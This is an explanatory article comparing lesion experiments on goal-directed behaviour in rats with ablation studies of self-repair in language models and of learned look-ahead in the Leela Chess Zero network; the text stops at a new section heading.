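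Researchers deliver no food in the last step. If they did, the rat might press less after tasting food it now dislikes, and that experience could weaken even a habit. A full rat might also press less for any food, so researchers compare it with a rat that has filled up on something else. They then offer the lever's food freely to check that the first rat has lost interest in it.

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the value of the food alone and changes whether pressing makes any difference. What matters is

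effect of pressing = p(food, given a press) − p(food, given no press)

Suppose a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet. The researcher then delivers free pellets when the rat isn't pressing, and raises their probability until it is also 5%. Pressing now gains the rat nothing, so a goal-directed rat should stop. If free pellets become more likely still, the rat gets less food by pressing than by not pressing, and it should stop sooner. Balleine's review of this research, *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, notes that when animals have learned several actions, they change only the action whose link to its outcome has changed. A general loss of interest would affect the other actions too.

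Rats usually pass both tests early in training. With enough practice they stop passing them, although they press the lever as readily as ever.

### Lesions that produce habits and lesions that prevent them

Balleine and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1998 that damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area in the middle of the rat's frontal lobes, disrupts goal-directed action. These rats learn to press a lever for food, but they keep pressing when the food has lost its value or when pressing no longer affects whether they get food.

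Lesions of the infralimbic cortex, which lies just below the prelimbic cortex, have the opposite effect. Researchers compared lesions of the two areas in rats that had each earned about 500 rewards with one lever and about 50 with another. The levers were in different chambers and delivered different foods. Before the tests, each rat ate its fill of one of the foods. The ten rats with intact brains pressed the lightly trained lever less when they were full of the food it delivered, but didn't do the same with the heavily trained lever. The ten rats with prelimbic lesions didn't make this adjustment on either lever, and the seven with infralimbic lesions made it on both.

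The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, has a similar division. *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, 2004) reports training rats to press for sugar on a reward schedule that tends to produce habits, then pairing the sugar with illness. Intact rats kept pressing, but rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, pressed less. Both groups cut their sugar consumption by a similar amount, so the lesions had not simply made the sugar more repellent. In a second experiment, rats with lesions in the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, kept pressing as intact rats did. Balleine's review also describes a 2005 experiment in which switching off the dorsomedial striatum immediately turned goal-directed actions into habits.

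| Area damaged or switched off | After training that normally leaves pressing goal-directed | After training that normally makes pressing a habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pressing falls | No fall |
| Prelimbic cortex | No fall | No fall |
| Infralimbic cortex | Pressing falls | Pressing falls |
| Dorsomedial striatum | No fall | No fall |
| Dorsolateral striatum | – | Pressing falls |

(The 2004 experiments on the dorsolateral striatum used only the schedule that produces habits.)

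These results form two double dissociations, one in the cortex and one in the striatum. They are more convincing than many others because the rat makes the same movement in both tasks, so neither can be physically harder. General damage also poorly explains the infralimbic and dorsolateral results, since rats with those lesions responded to the change in value better than intact rats did. Gregory's radio example is still a reason for caution about what each area does. The infralimbic cortex might drive the habit or hold back goal-directed control, and the lesion would have the same effect either way.

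A researcher who measured only how well the rats earned food would have missed the effects of the lesions. At the end of training, intact rats pressed the heavily trained lever 15.0 times a minute, rats with prelimbic lesions 15.3 times, and rats with infralimbic lesions 14.1 times. To detect the prelimbic rats' deficit, a researcher would need a test in which a habit and a goal-directed action lead to different behaviour.

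The dorsolateral lesions also show that a rat can have a goal-directed system that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Yin and colleagues suggest that when the habit system fails, control returns to the goal-directed one. Balleine goes further and describes both systems as always active and competing to control the action. So a rat that fails the devaluation test may still have everything it needs to pass. Similarly, Leela can find the right move in its middle layers and then play a different one.

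However, "habit" in these experiments means only that researchers detected no fall in pressing. A rat might also keep pressing because it has confused the two foods, or because it never learned which lever produced which food. The free-feeding check helps rule out the first explanation but not the second.

### Learning an action and performing it

Most early studies lesioned the prelimbic area before training, so the rats learned to press the lever with damaged brains. The results therefore could not show whether the area learns the link between action and outcome or uses it. Ostlund and Balleine (2005), in *Lesions of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Disrupt the Acquisition But Not the Expression*, tested this by making lesions either before or after the initial training. Rats lesioned before training failed the devaluation test, as expected, but rats given the same lesions afterwards passed it.

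Ostlund and Balleine also gave the rats a second test. After a rat has stopped pressing because no food comes, a free taste of one food tends to make it resume the action that used to produce that food. Both groups of lesioned rats resumed less vigorously than intact rats, but still chose the right action. The rats with early lesions had therefore learned something about which food went with which action, even though they failed the devaluation test. The researchers concluded that the area helps rats learn links between actions and outcomes but does not permanently store them, and that rats don't need the area to act on those links later.

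Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) addressed the same question with temporary inactivation in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* and, as their title indicates, also described a passing role. *Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a quite different task, in which rats had to learn how long to hold down a lever. Eight rats learned very poorly with the medial prefrontal cortex switched off, but switching it off in rats that had already learned the task did not affect their performance.

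Even learning of this kind may not always require the prelimbic cortex. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) found in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes in Instrumental Contingency* that rats with medial prefrontal lesions could still adjust to some changes in the link between pressing and reward.

Rats seem to need the prelimbic cortex to acquire goal-directed behaviour, although the evidence available in 1998 could reasonably have suggested that this region carries it out. The dorsomedial striatum is a better candidate for that role, because inactivating it affects actions the rat has already learned. Knockouts in neural networks are ordinarily done after training, so they avoid the mistake of confusing a part needed for learning with one that carries out the learned behaviour.

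### Switching off the hippocampus during planning

Devaluation involves a single action and its outcome. *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2017) used a task that comes closer to planning, which it defines as choosing actions using an internal model, meaning knowledge of what is likely to follow each action.

In this "two-step" task, the rat first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to place A and occasionally to place B, and right usually leads to B and occasionally to A. The rat may then find a reward at the place it reaches. Suppose it goes left, arrives unexpectedly at B and gets a reward. If it repeats whatever was last rewarded, it will go left again, but if it plans using its knowledge of the layout, it will go right, because right is more likely to lead to B. Each session contains many such choices, so the researchers could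 fit mathematical models to them and estimate how much each rat relied on planning.

The rats relied heavily on planning. They planned less when Miller and colleagues used the drug muscimol to switch off the dorsal hippocampus (the upper part of a structure important for memory and navigation). *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* points out that switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, also reduced planning. However, that area may not choose the action. Miller and others later recorded its activity and briefly disrupted it during a task of this type. They found that its signals about expected reward did not directly drive choice, but seemed to inform a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

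The hippocampal result was surprising, because earlier lesions of the dorsal hippocampus had left rats able to pass the devaluation test. Bradfield, Leung and colleagues, in *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus*, suspected that the amount of training explained the conflict. They trained rats for only a day or two on two levers that produced different foods, and tested them the next day. Rats failed the test if the researchers had switched off the dorsal hippocampus before either training or the test. Switching it off made no detectable difference after another four or five days of training, or in other rats that were trained just as briefly but tested a week later.

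Bradfield and colleagues then left the hippocampus working and tested the rats in a different, familiar chamber. This had the same effect as switching off the hippocampus. Rats with little training failed the test in the other chamber the next day, but they passed it after more training or a week's delay. The hippocampus may therefore supply a memory of the place where the rat learned the action, and the rat may need that memory only while the action is newly learned. In that case the knockout would stop goal-directed action by removing a memory it needs, without removing the process that weighs up the outcome.

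This may not explain the two-step result, because those rats had trained for a long time. Bradfield and colleagues suggest that when a task keeps changing, the brain might treat each change as a new event, which would keep the hippocampus involved. A more awkward possibility is that long training teaches rats rules that only look like planning. A rat following the rule "after a reward at B, go right" would make the same choices without using an internal model. The hippocampus might then matter because the rat has to remember where it found the last reward.

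Other tests also suggest that the hippocampus has a limited role. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), rats had to run home quickly from places that varied between trials. Muscimol in the hippocampus did not substantially lengthen their routes, although the researchers had expected a large effect. The hippocampus may still contribute in ways that task performance doesn't reflect. Rats at a junction sometimes pause and look back and forth before they choose. *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* describes a change in this behaviour in conditions where task performance hardly changed.

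### A loss that one test finds and another misses

*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tended to overlook relevant information in a game of four-in-a-row and searched fewer moves ahead. In a version of the two-step task, 30 such patients did no worse than 19 people with damage elsewhere or 20 healthy people. But none of the three groups showed any sign of using an internal model in that task, so the task could not have revealed the loss of such a model.

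The two standard tests for rats can give conflicting results as well. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, the 1998 work also included lesions of the insular cortex. Those rats failed the devaluation test but still adjusted normally when pressing stopped making a difference. A researcher who used only one test would have called the area either necessary for goal-directed action or irrelevant to it, depending on the test. The area is probably involved in knowing what the food is currently worth, which only the devaluation test requires.

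Passing the devaluation test doesn't rule out damage to goal-directed choice either. *Parafascicular Thalamic and Orbitofrontal Cortical Inputs to Striatum Represent States* (2021) reviews lesions of two brain areas. Rats with these lesions still pass basic devaluation tests but are impaired at choices that require keeping track of which situation they are in.

### One site or a circuit?

The evidence suggests that goal-directed behaviour depends on a circuit. Balleine describes a loop that runs from the prelimbic cortex to the dorsomedial striatum, then to the mediodorsal thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and back to the cortex. Damage to any of these three areas made rats insensitive in both tests, as we would expect if the behaviour needs every part of the loop. Experiments on the timing of prelimbic lesions suggest that the areas still have different jobs.

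Researchers have also tested the connections between areas, which is harder to do with ordinary lesions. One method is to damage the first area in the left half of the brain and the second in the right half. Each half then keeps one working area, but the two can't communicate within the same half. Coutureau, Marchand and Di Scala (2009) found that rats needed both the prelimbic cortex and the amygdala for goal-directed pressing, but not the link between them. By contrast, Balleine reports that rats can't acquire goal-directed actions without activity in the connections from the prelimbic cortex to the dorsomedial striatum on both sides of the brain. The amygdala probably contributes through the striatum too, since disconnecting those two areas impairs performance in the devaluation test.

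The circuit may not serve every learned action in the same way. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum in the acquisition of skilled action sequencing* (2022), the two parts of the striatum again had opposite roles when rats learned a sequence of actions, but neither prelimbic nor infralimbic lesions affected how well the rats learned the sequence.

These lesions are good evidence of involvement, and in the dorsomedial striatum they come closer to evidence of execution. They are much weaker evidence about whether the circuit is sufficient. To test that, researchers would have to keep the circuit and remove every other area that might evaluate outcomes, while leaving the rat able to see the lever, press it and want food. They can't do this surgically in a rat, but they can attempt the equivalent in an artificial network.

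## How do trained networks make up for a removed part?

Removing an attention head from a language model often does less damage than the head's own contribution would suggest, even though the weights stay fixed. In this effect, which researchers call self-repair, the remaining heads and layers produce different outputs once the head is gone, and these changes can make up for much of the lost contribution.

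The residual stream makes self-repair possible because later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it. Suppose a head in layer 9 normally writes a signal for the word "Mary", and a head in layer 10 reads the stream. If a researcher removes the layer 9 head, the layer 10 head receives a different input and so produces a different output in the same run.

### Direct and total effect

A language model ends each run by giving every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes a word more probable. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so the correct word's logit is very nearly a sum with one term per component. Each term is that component's direct effect. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the logit when everything downstream responds to the removal.

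Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In one example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit. Removing the head reduces this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the later layers' output stayed the same, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

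This 0.3 could arise in two ways. A later component might add 0.3 more once the head is removed. Or it might have been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head, and stop when the head is gone. In the second case, nothing has taken over the head's function, and the head only ever contributed a net 0.2 to the final answer. The formula gives the same result in both cases.

A component can also have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, if later components use the information it supplies. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most of the prompts and layers they tested. We might have expected it to be at least as large, since removing a component also deprives later ones of its information.

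### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced how this model chooses "Mary" to complete the sentence about Mary and John at the store. Three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it into the prediction. Two "negative name movers" also attend to the name but lower its logit. When the three name movers are knocked out, other heads, which the paper calls "backup name movers", replace them.

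In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover again, using the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which was 2.57 in the intact model. Removing the three name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again while holding each backup's output at its value from the intact run. The difference fell by roughly another 0.6, so the backups' response had been limiting the drop.

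McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. This ruled out dropout as a general explanation for the backups. It had been the first explanation offered, because a network trained with dropout would clearly benefit from having backups.

"The Hydra Effect" studied a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the cases the paper illustrates, one later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

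Part of the repair came from late feed-forward layers rather than new heads. These layers normally reduce the logit of the model's preferred word, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the researchers removed an attention layer that supported this word, the late layers erased less. In the middle of the network, the extra attention and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The proportions varied with depth. After a knockout at layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from weaker erasure, although the size of the response was most predictable there.

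### Repair on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, they used a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data. They repeated the experiment on models from several families and, for each head, examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family.

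The repair was usually partial and varied a great deal. Removing the same head could do full damage at one token and none at the next. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, so the model gave the correct word a higher logit without the head than with it. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage done by removal. Averages hide most of this variation, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain it.

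### Where the repair comes from

One mechanism needs no other component to take over anything. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor, S, that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the new factor, S′, is also smaller, and dividing by it magnifies everything that is left. If nothing else responds, then

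change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% difference in scale makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to get this figure, and they treat it as a rough guide. The choice of replacement value also matters. In one model, setting a helpful head in the last layer to zero could raise the logit of the correct word, although only normalization could still change in response.

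Networks also make up for a removed head when neurons that normally erase part of its output stop doing so. Rushing and Nanda traced this mechanism to small numbers of neurons. When they removed a head from Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, even though each feed-forward layer has 11,008 neurons. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

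Attention heads can also make up for a removed part. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's logit, which keeps the model from being overconfident about repeating it. When the heads that copy the word are removed, this head has nothing to suppress, so it stops lowering the logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

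The backup name movers are different because they can copy names themselves. Rushing and Nanda saw them do this in ordinary text while the regular name movers were still in place. The backups also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the version of the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components refine the network's current guess at the next word, with each layer correcting errors that remain. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. If the text calls for a name, the first capable head supplies it and may also signal that it has done so. Without that head, the residual stream still lacks the name, and a later head can supply it. In support of the hypothesis, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. However, the network did not seem to make up for the loss of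 heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous word, so the hypothesis probably covers only part of what a network does.

### Do the backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no idle backup switches on when another part fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from a dose of 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between its values for true and false statements) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). At each step, they measured what other parts contributed to the verdict.

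A part that switched on after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then more. What they found was closer to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For example, a part with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The part follows the same rule at every dose, though a researcher who saw only these two values might think it had changed its behavior to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight. Of the 81 parts they tested, 52 were counterweights and another 16 had positive slopes. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

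The law is good evidence that self-repair is gradual. It doesn't rule out real backups, because a negative slope can describe a part that starts adding more as well as one that stops subtracting. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment were already helping before the knockout and helped more after it. They went from 0.57 to 1.68, which would be a baseline of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task at one position in the text, and the response levels off at doses beyond −1.

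The size of knockouts helps to explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose that a neuron has a value of 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the signal. If a researcher instead sets the neuron to zero while the model processes the true statement, the dose, measured from the midpoint, is −3. This is a much stronger "false" signal than the −1 that the false statement normally produces. The same procedure gives a different dose for every pair of statements.

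Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a whole head usually shrinks the residual stream, while switching one neuron from its value for a true statement to its value for a false one may not.

### Self-repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found less repair in larger models, whereas one might expect more if training specifically favored spare parts. The study compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the name task, the researchers removed heads that retrieve the correct name until the lost direct contribution was 0.5 in each model. The smallest model made up for the whole loss and did slightly better than before. In the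 largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained in the output.

Much of the difference came from the heads that suppress copying. In the smallest model, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1, so a lot of support returned when they suppressed less. In the largest, they reduced it by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models raise the name's lead too far in their middle layers and reduce it later. They found this overshoot in the four smaller models but not in the two largest.

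They also tested how much the responses mattered by freezing them, this time after removing a direct contribution between 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives the fall in the correct name's lead for three of the models. A negative number means the lead grew.

| Model size | Contribution removed | All parts free to respond | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
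| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the backups in the 12-billion-weight model worsened its performance by another 0.30, although the direct contributions of the remaining heads had risen by only 0.07 in total. The large model therefore still had backups that mattered, but they were more scattered. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful response, whereas one was enough in the 1-billion-weight model. Some heads may have responded in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test this.

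It is too early to conclude that self-repair disappears with size, because the Pythia results come from one kind of sentence and 12 billion weights is small by current standards. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-weight model, although they removed whole layers and tested a different task. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups also gave useful results in eight models other than GPT-2. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores, the numbers that set how strongly a head attends to each position, in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

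### True backup or by-product?

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because backup components seem to waste resources on protecting a network from damage that doesn't occur in use. They conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, so a network with backups would perform better.

Most of the self-repair that researchers have measured seems more likely to be a by-product than something training produced to protect against damage. Normalization has other uses and would magnify what remains after almost any loss. Copy suppression makes the intact model better calibrated, and it weakens after a knockout because of how it works. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training of GPT-2 small on the name task steadily increased self-repair after the loss of one name mover, until the pattern abruptly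 changed. Self-repair can evidently grow without anyone training a model to withstand damage.

The word "backup" fits the backup name movers better, since they can do the removed heads' job. But they also copy names in ordinary text, so they may just be heads with overlapping abilities rather than heads that training produced to cover for a loss. This is closer to degeneracy in yeast than to the active response of the zebrafish mutants.

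What the repairing parts can do matters more for locating an optimizer than the origin of the repair. If a network still plans after losing a suspected planner because other heads that can plan take over, the suspected planner was not the only one. If the repair comes from normalization or weaker suppression, there may be no second planner. A trace of the plan, or a heuristic that favours the same move, may have become strong enough to decide the output.

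### What this means for a suspected planner

A small effect after a knockout is weak evidence that the removed part had a small role. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 0.5, of which the network repairs 0.3, while head B has a direct effect of 0.3, none of which is repaired. Removing A then has a total effect of 0.2 and removing B has one of 0.3, so a ranking by total effect puts B first, although A contributes more in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues warn that automated searches that rank parts this way will get the intact network's structure wrong. Rushing and Nanda are less worried, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and repair is seldom complete. A search should still find the most important parts, but it may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

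Ranking by direct effect would not solve the problem for a planner. A planner in the middle layers might only pass later layers the move to support and never write to the output, in which case its direct effect would be close to zero however much planning it did. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct effects. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether the layer that responded had replaced the missing information or only its effect on the logits. So it remains unclear whether networks repair the loss of an intermediate step, such as a plan, as they repair the loss of a name.

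A part that takes over after damage may not have been doing the job before. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any method that examines parts one at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the main heads are missing. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they replaced the main heads in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out, so general damage doesn't explain the response.

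This method has to start with a good candidate for the main planner. It was also much less accurate on other tasks, where its rankings agreed only weakly with how much repair each head provided.

Freezing a suspected backup can then show whether it is responsible for the recovery, but this is harder to do for a planner than for a name mover. The frozen values come from the intact run, so if a later head normally receives the plan, its frozen output will still carry the plan after the researcher removes the planner. Freezing every later component would preserve almost all of the plan's influence on the output, and the planner would appear to do nothing. A researcher would have to freeze only the suspected replacements, and first check that their outputs in the intact run don't already contain the plan.

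## Is look-ahead localized in a chess network?

To test for backup planners, a researcher first needs a good candidate for the main planner. Candidates are easier to find in Leela Chess Zero than in a language model, because each square of the chessboard has its own residual stream. At the end, the network scores each legal move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square, then turns the scores into probabilities.

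Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might store information about future moves on those moves' squares too. If so, interfering with the information stored on a future move's square should change the move Leela chooses now. The network plays well even without its external search program. A slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

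### The squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move, and the database lists the best moves that follow it. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the network makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook checkmates from h4.

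"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" kept a puzzle only if a much smaller chess network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each one at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, because heuristics simple enough for the small network don't solve these puzzles. But the results describe unusually tactical positions that Leela gets right, and they may not apply to its ordinary play.

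For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the smaller network's, since such changes probably matter only to a player who looks ahead. Then they patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

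They measured the damage in log odds. For a move with probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

For comparison, the researchers found the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target square of the first move. These squares caused an average reduction of 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The comparison was demanding because the researchers picked the most damaging of about 61 squares separately for each puzzle.

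The square that mattered most was the altered square in early layers, the target of the third move in the middle layers, and the target of the first move in the last layers. Leela therefore seems to compute information about the third move at that move's target square, then pass it to the first move's target square, where it scores the first move.

### The head that carries information back

When Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, which set how much information each square takes from every square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 set how much the first move's target square takes from the third move's target square.

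The researchers set this single entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together did far less damage. The network has about 1.5 million such entries, so this knockout is very precise.

This is good evidence that the entry is involved in look-ahead, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles. The entry also seems to carry information about the third move rather than work out the move itself, because earlier layers have already put useful information on that move's square by the time L12H12 reads from it.

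Other heads may do more of that work. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns by eye and found many heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, and others that connect squares along bishop or rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads and suggest that the network uses them to examine what a piece could do after a future move. For example, if the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could identify which squares it would attack from there.

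To test this, they blocked information from flowing from the third move's target square to other squares through the attention heads that matched the moving piece. They left one connection open, to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, since a shorter line may leave nothing to examine. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking a random square, or the heads for a different kind of piece, had little effect.

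These heads are therefore better candidates for doing look-ahead, but they are not a small module. The network has 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which make up 78 of its 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly through the layers. They probably also help with simpler tasks, such as working out which pieces a knight attacks now. The researchers blocked all the matching heads at once, so the result doesn't show how few of them would be enough.

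Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the activations, given the target square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy was this high partly because they selected puzzles with one clear line of play. The classifier shows only that the activations contain this information, but the patching experiments show that the network uses it.

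### Different positions, different heads

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the original collection, the figure was 47%. Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments on the puzzles in which the two squares differ and found generally weaker effects. For L12H12 the result reversed, so the other 4,095 entries mattered more than the one that links the third move to the first.

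Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed this up by sorting puzzles according to which moves share a target square. He labelled each new square with the next number, so "112" means that the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. When he patched single heads in three-move puzzles, the important heads depended on the type:

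| Type | Target squares | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | First two moves the same | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three the same | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | Last two moves the same | None |
| 123 | All different | None |

L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate. In longer lines without checkmate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, seems to do similar work. An average over all the puzzles would hide these differences and make L12H12 look like a general look-ahead head.

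The last two rows are hard to interpret. Several heads might carry the same information, so that removing any one of them has little effect, or many heads might each contribute a little. Look-ahead might also matter less in these positions. Cruz acknowledges that his methods may miss effects spread over several components. A researcher would have to remove heads in groups to tell these cases apart.

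Cruz also studied moves further ahead. In puzzles with seven moves, four by the network's side and three by its opponent, a classifier could predict the target squares of later moves, but less accurately the further away they were. For the seventh move, its accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle, and L12H12 appeared to carry information back from that square as well.

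Leela seems to use some of the same machinery for distant moves as for near ones. An arrangement of squares that produced a strong effect over moves one to three tended to produce one over moves three to five too. We would expect this if Leela had learned a general way of following a line, instead of separate rules for each depth. However, Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

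The results for the opponent's moves are harder to explain. Classifiers could predict these moves from the activations, but patching their target squares had little direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

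### More than one line of play

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about 50%, and in which the first and third moves of the two lines went to four different squares. When he patched the third move of one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely.

So Leela represents later moves from both lines, and both affect its choice. L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line separately. These results look more like search than those from single lines, but heuristics that scored each line by its pattern would produce the same competition between lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one leading move makes the other more likely.

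### Right moves that disappear

To find the puzzles in which Leela's later layers override a correct move, Sandmann and colleagues checked which move it favours partway through a run. They switched off every attention and feed-forward block after a chosen layer, and let the network's output stage read what was left. This is a large knockout that keeps only the earlier part of the network. They then had these shortened networks play one another, always choosing the most probable move, and gave each one a chess rating:

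| Last layer kept (numbered from 0 to 14) | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (whole network) | 2268 |

The last four layers add more to the rating than all the earlier ones together. But they work on what the earlier layers have computed, so this doesn't mean that planning happens in the last four.

Sandmann and colleagues call the positions with overridden moves forgotten puzzles. They used selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, but required Leela to favour the right first move in some earlier layer and not at the output. Leela also had to find the player's later moves when given the earlier ones. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

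In one forgotten puzzle, sacrificing the queen on c8 forces checkmate. With everything after layer 12 switched off, the network gives this move a probability of 61.5%. The whole network gives it only 28.7%, and gives 63.7% to capturing on a7 with the queen, which leads to a lost position. Most of the forgotten puzzles also have a winning line that involves a sacrifice (87.3%), and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

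### Was look-ahead behind the forgotten moves?

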